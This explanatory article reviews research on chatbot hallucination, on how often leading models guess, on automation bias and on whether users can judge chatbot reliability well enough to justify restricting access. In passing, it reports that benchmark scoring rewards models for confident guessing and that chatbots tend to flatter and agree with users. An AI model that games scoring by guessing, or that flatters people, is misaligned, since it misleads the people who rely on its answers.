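# Whether ordinary users can judge how far to trust chatbots, and whether that justifies restricting access

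## Background: chatbot errors, calibrated trust and the argument for restriction

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. Each runs on a large language model, which produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. The answers are fluent whether or not they are right. Most people who read them are lay users, who have no professional knowledge of the subject they ask about or of how the system works.

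Experiments can test whether lay users know how far to rely on a chatbot's answer. It is partly a moral question whether their mistakes would justify keeping chatbots from them for their own good, and societies have faced similar questions over prescription drugs and seat belts. In both debates, people use words such as "trust" and "calibration" in several senses, and they can easily switch from one sense to another within an argument.

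### Why wrong answers sound like right ones

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a vast collection of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model until it follows instructions and gives answers that people rate well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors begin in pretraining and remain after post-training.

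The researchers attribute errors from the first stage of training partly to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from enough text because spelling has patterns, but nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, and 364 wrong dates read as plausibly as the right one. The researchers proved, for an idealised version of such arbitrary facts, that a base model whose probabilities fit its training text will err at a rate at least close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, though it will seldom make a mistake about one that appears often, such as Einstein's. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three wrong dates in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June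 and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and declining is better.

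Researchers dispute how far such errors can be avoided, but the two sides are closer than they look because they define the errors differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination (the field's word for plausible falsehoods) on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a calculator and a table of checked answers would never hallucinate if it returned "I don't know" to everything else. The proof counts any output that differs from the true answer as a failure, including "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues don't count declining to answer as an error. Developers can therefore reduce false answers by making chatbots decline more often, but this makes them less useful.

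Some of chatbots' confident tone comes from their training text. Encyclopedias rarely hedge, and a model that imitates them will describe even a time machine in the style of a reference work. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps" in the output of small and mostly old models without post-training. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, hedged in 5.0% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.7% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, a difference well within chance. The largest GPT-2 assigned a far lower probability to invented history than to real history, but it did not hedge more often about the invented history.

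Post-training also teaches models to sound confident. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, and developers tune models to please raters. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the probabilities the base model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was looser after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

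Asking a chatbot how sure it is does not solve the problem. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 freely downloadable models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models internally assigned to their answers. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Post-trained models also matched stated confidence to actual accuracy less closely than base models did, with an average gap of 0.29 against 0.19. The researchers note that the internal probabilities are themselves an imperfect guide to truth. The study therefore shows that stated confidence only weakly reflects those probabilities, but leaves open how reliable the probabilities are.

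Those were mostly modest models. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test was more generous because it allowed for a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so that an attentive reader could learn what it means. To estimate internal confidence, they put each question to the model repeatedly and counted how often the new answers contradicted the original. Average confidence differed little between hedging phrases, and it varied with the kind of task. The phrases kept a rough order of confidence, but much of that order came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences were left out, the consistency score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader may therefore learn something from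 whether a model hedges, but rather little from which hedging phrase it uses.

### How often leading models guess, and how many people use them

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 unpublished factual questions during which models can't search the web or use other tools. The firm reports each model's accuracy and, separately, its "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this rate is the share it answers wrongly rather than declining to answer.

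In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put that rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum reasoning setting. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test, so a model can know many facts and still guess more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google was then offering Carbon only to selected users.

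These percentages are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not overall error rates. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The questions are also not typical of what people ask. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed from the current version those that models almost always answered correctly, and the chatbots people actually use can often search the web. Still, guessing varies more than tenfold between leading models released around the same time. That fits the view that guessing depends largely on training choices, and it will matter to any claim that only restriction can help.

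OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. At that scale, an error that hurt only one user in 100,000 each week would hurt 12,000 people, and a correct answer that spared the same share serious harm would spare just as many.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief or expectation that one can depend on a chatbot's answers. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, describe it as a belief, held under uncertainty, that the system will help users reach their goal. Reliance is behaviour, such as adopting the answer or acting on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that trust does not translate neatly into reliance, since people also rely on a system to save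 time or effort, or to find out what it can do. A student who distrusts chatbots may paste in an answer because an essay is due, while a nurse who trusts them may still look up a dose. Surveys of trust therefore cannot replace measurements of reliance, and making people more distrustful will not necessarily protect them.

Users can rely on a chatbot too much or too little. Overreliance means following a wrong answer, or following answers more often than the system's accuracy warrants. It is related to automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct answer. Underreliance can also harm users, as when someone ignores a correct warning to see a doctor, though public discussion focuses on overreliance.

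Counting how often people's final answers match the chatbot's overstates reliance, because some people would have given that answer anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that correct for this, both of which require recording a person's own answer before they see the advice. The first is how often people switch to the advice. The second, "weight of advice", suits numerical estimates and divides how far a person's estimate moves by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a town has 200,000 inhabitants, sees the chatbot's estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

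Whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad depends on whether 300,000 was right. To judge whether reliance is appropriate, researchers have to look separately at what people do with the system's right answers and with its wrong ones. Alternatively, they can set that question aside and test whether people reach better answers with the system than without it. The same person can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

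### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on a system and how often it is right. Discrimination is the ability to follow right answers more often than wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time does not discriminate at all. But if they would have been right 70% of the time on their own, accepting every answer still raises their accuracy from 70% to 95%.

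An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. When a user rejects an answer, they rely on their own judgement, which is right half the time.

| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Total followed | d′ | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the chatbot | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
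| Accepts four in five, at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 0 | 74 |
| Selective | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 1.53 | 82 |
| Selective and wary | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50 | 1.53 | 73 |

The column headed d′ (pronounced "d-prime") holds the discrimination index, which psychologists borrowed from the study of radar operators and faint signals:

d′ = z(rate of following right answers) − z(rate of following wrong answers)

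Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The selective user follows 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. A user who follows both kinds equally often scores zero, and one who follows wrong answers more often scores below zero. Because z is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, researchers adjust such rates slightly toward 50% before calculating d′, though d′ is still zero if the two rates are equal.

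Unlike a plain difference between the two rates, d′ measures how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones separately from the user's general willingness to follow the chatbot. The wary user in the last row follows 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, yet has the same d′ as the selective user above. Wariness alone explains why the wary user ends up with 73 right answers and the selective user with 82.

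A user who accepts a random 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average. That user ends up with 74 right answers out of 100, six fewer than a user who accepts every answer. Relying on a system as often as it is right gains nothing unless the user can also pick which answers to accept. A finding that people "trust chatbots about the right amount" would therefore be very weak evidence that they can catch errors.

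Discrimination can even leave a user with fewer right answers. If the chatbot's accuracy rises to 95% and the selective user's habits stay the same, the user rejects 9.5 right answers for every three wrong ones caught. The user finishes with about 92 right answers out of 100, compared with 95 from accepting everything. To benefit from the same ability at this accuracy, the user would have to become less suspicious. All of this assumes that every mistake is equally serious. If one of the chatbot's five errors concerns a drug interaction and the 95 right answers concern films, the number of right answers is a poor measure of how well the user has done.

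### When checking pays

Users have a third option besides following and rejecting, which is to check. Checking pays when

(chance of error) × (chance that checking catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking.

Suppose a chatbot's bus times are wrong 5% of the time, checking the timetable catches 80% of those errors, and a missed bus wastes 30 minutes. Checking then saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes, so it is not worthwhile if it takes three minutes. If the question is instead about a dose of medicine, with the same probabilities, and a wrong dose means a week of illness, the expected saving is nearly seven hours, against perhaps twenty minutes for a call to a pharmacist. An experiment that finds people failing to check therefore does not show that they judge badly unless it also shows that something was at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the same trade-off, noting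 that people have limited time and attention and may default to the system's output when a task requires more than they can spare.

The chance of error is the hard term in the rule to estimate, because it varies from answer to answer and the user sees only the prose. Discrimination helps here even when it is too weak to justify rejecting any answer outright. Suppose five of 100 bus times are wrong, and a traveller picks out ten that look doubtful, three of which are wrong. Each of the ten then has a 30% chance of being wrong, and checking it saves 7.2 minutes on average, which justifies the three minutes the check takes. Checking the other ninety is still a waste of time. A uniformly confident tone removes the cue people could use to decide which answers to check when their time is limited, and leaves them to check everything, which takes too long, or nothing.

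This simplified rule assumes that checking never overturns a right answer and that anyone who catches an error can then find the correct one. Both assumptions make checking look more useful, and they are least likely to hold for people who know least about the subject.

### The argument for restricting access

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism by whether the choice was sufficiently voluntary. Restricting access to chatbots can mean anything from blocking answers on one topic to withdrawing the product from the public, and not every such restriction is paternalistic. A company that blocks instructions for making a weapon is protecting other people, so it doesn't have to show that the restriction benefits the user. The argument considered here concerns the user's own good.

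1. Chatbots make errors that matter.
2. Lay users cannot discount those errors well enough.
3. Access therefore leaves lay users worse off than their alternatives would.
4. Milder measures, such as warnings or better-designed answers, do not cure this.
5. Protecting people from such harm justifies overriding their choice.
6. Those who would restrict access judge better than users do.

Therefore somebody ought to restrict lay users' access to chatbots for the users' own good.

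Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The first would be false if errors were concentrated in obscure trivia rather than in questions people act on, and a 59% rate of guessing on hard factual questions does not show whether they are. The second would be false if people followed wrong answers much less often than right ones, or checked answers when the stakes were high. The second also depends on what counts as "well enough", which someone has to define.

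The "therefore" in the third premise is unjustified, because someone who judges a good source poorly can still do better than someone with good judgement and no source. In the table above, the user who accepts everything shows no discrimination between right and wrong answers, yet gets 80 answers right, against 50 without the chatbot. Whether access helps depends on what the user would otherwise rely on, which could be a doctor, a search engine, a confident relative or nothing. Access can also benefit most users while seriously harming a few, and an average would hide that harm.

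Even if the third premise holds, the fourth fails if a less burdensome change would remove most of the harm. The gap between guessing rates of 4% and 59% suggests that the model itself is one place to look for such a change. The fifth premise is a moral claim, so no experiment could refute someone who accepts every factual claim in the list but still holds that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes. Supporters of restriction can reply that someone misled about a chatbot's reliability never really chose the risk. The sixth premise fails if users judge badly but those restricting access judge worse. A company trying to avoid lawsuits, or a government trying to quiet critics, may block answers that would have helped, and the people who never received them will seldom know to complain.

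The argument depends on all six premises, so its conclusion is less secure than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. The premises are not independent, and supporters can make the argument more likely to hold by proposing a narrower restriction. A rule that covers one dangerous topic, or one group of users such as children, requires the premises to hold only for that topic or group.

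## Automation bias and algorithm aversion before chatbots

Researchers were testing whether people can disregard a machine when it is wrong long before chatbots built on large language models appeared. Starting in the last decades of the twentieth century, engineers and psychologists studied how people used autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids. Later work on chatbots borrowed most of its vocabulary from these studies. It also inherited the puzzle of why people in some experiments followed a machine that their own instruments contradicted, while people in others stopped using one that clearly performed better than they did.

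### Misuse, disuse and complacency

When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned in the 1990s, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, used these cases to illustrate Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) distinction between misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without regard to how well people can do the rest of it.

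Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, often because designers had not considered how rare the fault was. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal checks. In a million checks, it will sound for 990 real faults and 9,990 times when there is no fault. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss real faults that could be as serious as a fire.

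Complacency is lax monitoring of a machine that nearly always works. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See reviewed, more trusting people noticed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust as a machine's performance changes, but they left this possibility for others to investigate.

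### Appropriate reliance

Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. In their account, people's beliefs about a machine affect how much they trust it, and that trust affects how they intend to use it, but workload or time pressure can keep them from acting on that intention.

They applied the idea of calibration to trust rather than to reliance, and added two terms for how well trust fits a machine's abilities. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in ability, so someone who trusts an excellent system and a poor one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. For example, a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a crosswind. A person needs both to catch individual errors.

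Lee and See also distinguished three kinds of information people can base their trust on: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these can be fragile.

### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information.

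*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the design and results at length. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took more of their attention than anything else. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

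Half the students had only the map and gauges. The other half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned this group that the aid might miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%, although the map or gauges contradicted every one. Only one student obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

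Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported these percentages as a warning about cockpit design but did not mention that students with the aid did better overall.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | about 6 (implied by the total) | 2.08 |
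| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

People with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses than people without it where it worked, and about six fewer where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events where it failed.

Both the total and its parts are imperfect measures. Students without the aid received no false instructions, so they were unlikely to make errors on the last six events. On the silent events, the researchers counted any response as noticing, even a wrong one, which may partly explain why students without the aid scored 97% there but only 82% on the ordinary events. The total also gives every event equal weight, but in a real aircraft one false engine-fire warning could matter more than all the points on the map.

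The students relied too much on the aid when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but on average the students estimated 81% and 82%. A survey of their opinions would therefore have suggested that they trusted it too little.

The students could tell right prompts from wrong ones to some degree. If a correct response to a correct prompt counts as following it, they followed about 94% of the right prompts and 65% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.2. But they had perfect instruments in front of them throughout. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also obeyed more false instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

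Skitka also reported a follow-up in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member, being ordered to verify every instruction, and seeing the word "Verify" on the display each made no difference to either kind of error. Students who had automation bias explained to them in advance obeyed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors.

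Professional experience did not remove the problem. In a more realistic simulation described by Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although five other indicators were available. Afterwards they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared.

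Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern in an air traffic control task. People were more accurate with the aid than without it when the aid was right, and less accurate when it was wrong.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In five experiments with more than 2,300 participants, people could earn money by backing a statistical model that forecast better than people did.

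In the first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used information from real applications to predict each student's success as a percentile of the class. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 and their own $1.38.

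People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Both the model and the people had made plenty of visible errors. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, the model missed by an average of 23 percentiles and the people by 27. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

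Later experiments in the series found the same effect when people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and when the model's advantage was far larger. In a task about airline passenger numbers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reported that this aversion can be partly overcome, because people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

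Other researchers began to cite the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* that it does not show this, because its participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a person.

Logg and colleagues instead gave participants the same advice but varied its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, then gave a final estimate after seeing the advice "163 pounds". Some believed that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between them, averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. At those averages, someone who first guessed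 140 pounds would have ended at about 150 with the algorithm's advice and 147 with the people's. Participants also relied more on advice attributed to an algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on it too little. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so nearly everyone would have been most accurate if they had simply adopted the advice. They could not have known that, but people in such experiments generally give advice less weight than they should to be most accurate. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly used the algorithm's advice even less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

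### Which conditions favour which result

In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people show neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them. People may underuse a good system because they cannot see how it works, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind it. They may also follow a flawed system, or hand a decision to a machine to avoid responsibility for it. Irlenbusch cautions that some resistance is principled, as when people object to machines making certain kinds of decisions at all. *In Praise of Computation* likewise reports that people split about equally when they simply choose between a human and an algorithm. Many moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

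The older experiments suggest that aversion is more likely after people have watched the algorithm make mistakes, and when using it means giving up their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. In the earlier studies they reviewed, people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. Appreciation seems more likely when the question has a definite answer, the alternative is a stranger's opinion and people have not seen the algorithm fail.

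The visibility of errors may also help explain why some studies found algorithm aversion and others found automation bias. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result beside every forecast, so they could not overlook the model's mistakes. Skitka's students had to notice the aid's mistakes themselves while busy with a joystick. People can be too harsh on errors they see and still miss many others. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is an inference, because no experiment described here varied only whether participants were shown the errors.

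### What carries over to chatbots

Participants in the cockpit experiments had a reliable instrument in view, so Skitka's students could detect a false instruction at a glance. Chatbot users often lack such an instrument. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may have to call a pharmacist to check the answer, and someone who asks whether to leave a job has no equivalent instrument to check. If people missed errors when checking took a second, there is little reason to expect them to check more when it takes twenty minutes.

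Other differences could make chatbot users less likely to follow wrong advice. Most of them are not steering a simulated aircraft while they read, and they can usually take as long as they like. The 65% obedience rate in the simulator is therefore a poor forecast of how often people will follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

The form of the output has also changed. Skitka's aid gave short prompts about a few kinds of event, and each was either right or wrong. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model's answer can be partly right, or can concern a matter with no agreed right answer. Experiments on AI reliance multiplied from about 2020, but most used systems that predicted a single label, and the first ones on language models mostly asked people to judge whether statements were true or false. Measures from such experiments are hard to apply to a page of advice with one bad paragraph. Omission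 errors are especially hard to count because users will not report a missing warning if they never learn it was left out.

A chatbot also gives reasons for its answers. These could help a user who spots a faulty step, or make a wrong conclusion more convincing, and experiments with gauges and percentile forecasts cannot show which effect is stronger. Unlike the cockpit aid, a chatbot can flatter its users. Ibrahim and colleagues say that chatbots tend to agree with users, which removes one of the usual signs that something needs checking.

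Finally, the operators in these studies could learn how one machine performed one task. Even Skitka's undergraduates had two practice sessions and an accurate description of how their aid might fail. A chatbot answers questions about tax, rashes and poetry in the same tone, and its reliability in one subject may be a poor guide to its reliability in another. In Lee and See's terms, its users need highly specific trust, but they must form it from scattered experience and their beliefs about how the system works.

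## What users believe about how chatbots work and fail

A mental model is a user's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and where it fails. Few people put theirs into words, but it guides what they ask a chatbot and which answers they question. Someone who has seen a chatbot explain capital gains tax correctly will probably trust it to calculate the tax owed too. That would be a safe inference with an accountant, because people who understand the tax can nearly always do the arithmetic. A chatbot's skill at one task may not predict its skill at a related one, and a user who assumes it does will accept some answers that need checking and check others that don't.

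### Generalising from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used the term "human generalization function" for how people infer, from a model's answer to one question, whether it will get another right. They argued that a more capable model can do worse in use if it misleads people about its limits. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, assumes it can also do the easier kind, and gives it everything. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model produces 100 right answers, and the second produces 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Whether the user is worse off with the second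 model depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked online respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks covering academic subjects, professional knowledge and reasoning.

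For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates of success on the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when an estimate would change. Its predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one case, it predicted that a wrong answer to an easy question about colours would lower people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, while a right answer would make little difference, much as if they were judging a chemistry student.

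Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, failed differently from a student. In three cases, people who saw it answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get a second one right, but it got the second one wrong. It calculated an economic quantity correctly, then made a mistake in basic arithmetic. It correctly stated what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify who had done something clearly wrong when given one person who stabbed somebody and another who took away a son's games for skipping school. It also correctly followed players swapping positions in one football match, but not in an almost identical one.

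The researchers then scored eight models by how well people's predicted beliefs matched what each model could do. When trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as doubting a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. That second score depends almost entirely on how far people believe wrong answers, so 0.379 means they would have given GPT-4 just over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. The gaps between models are small and rest on 500 sampled pairs and on human beliefs predicted by a program. It is safer to conclude that people would have overestimated every model than that they would have overestimated GPT-4 the most.

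A later experiment tested whether similar beliefs predict what people do. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that opened with the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. After each question, participants rated how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. These ratings were a better predictor of whether participants agreed with the chatbot than whether its answer was right. A right answer roughly tripled the odds of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived difficulty cut those odds by more than 80%.

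When participants thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they were more accurate if the chatbot was wrong, less accurate if it was right, and slightly less accurate overall. They rated difficulty after answering, so the link may exist partly because they called a question hard once they had decided the chatbot was wrong.

Users' beliefs about chatbots also go out of date. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions for which users of a public comparison site had marked both chatbots' answers as bad. Newer models answered most of those questions correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. A user who learned a chatbot's weak points a year or two ago may now doubt answers that are correct.

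### How sure readers think a chatbot is

A reader with no opinion about a chatbot's general abilities might still find clues in its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much these clues help. Across the two main experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability, hidden from readers, that the model internally assigned to its answer.

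In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If the estimates follow bell curves, this gives a d′, a measure of how well people tell two things apart, of about 0.3. Skitka's students scored roughly 1.2 in the flight simulator, where they had accurate instruments to compare with the aid.

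Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right, so a reader who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does not explain as easily why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

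In the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the chatbot's choice as their own final answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, their answers were right in 33% of cases, while the chatbot answers they rejected were right in 39%. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had little basis for correcting the chatbot.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), less confident with short ones (about 24 to 34 words), and least confident when the answer came with only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to matter. For readers who didn't know the subject,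 the extra reasons mainly made the answer more persuasive. Readers did lower their estimates when they read "I am not sure", so part of the problem is what chatbots tell them.

### How a chatbot's manner changes belief

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, examines whether a conversational manner makes people more willing to believe false information. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received misinformation in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who used a more conversational version found the information more credible, but those who actively used a verification tool became more doubtful.

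Liao and Sundar explain the effect with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational manner makes this assumption less likely to come to mind. But the assumption has very little to do with whether a machine gets its facts right, since knowing that ginger does not cure cancer doesn't require detecting emotions. If the assumption protected people from false claims, it did so by accident, and a chatbot could weaken it by sounding conversational without becoming any more or less accurate.

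The experiment measured how credible people found the chatbot, not what they would have done about a real illness. All participants received false information, so the experiment could not show how a conversational manner affects belief in true answers. A conversational manner may raise that belief just as much. If so, it would make people more willing to follow a chatbot but no worse at judging when they should.

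*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), covers people's tendency to credit AI systems with human qualities. Fluent language has nearly always come from a person who understood it, so readers easily infer a mind behind a chatbot's sentences, and knowing that they are talking to a computer may not stop them. The review also discusses an objection to the word "hallucination", which may suggest that a chatbot normally perceives the world and has briefly misperceived it. A user who thinks of errors this way might expect them to look strange, but many look like any other answer.

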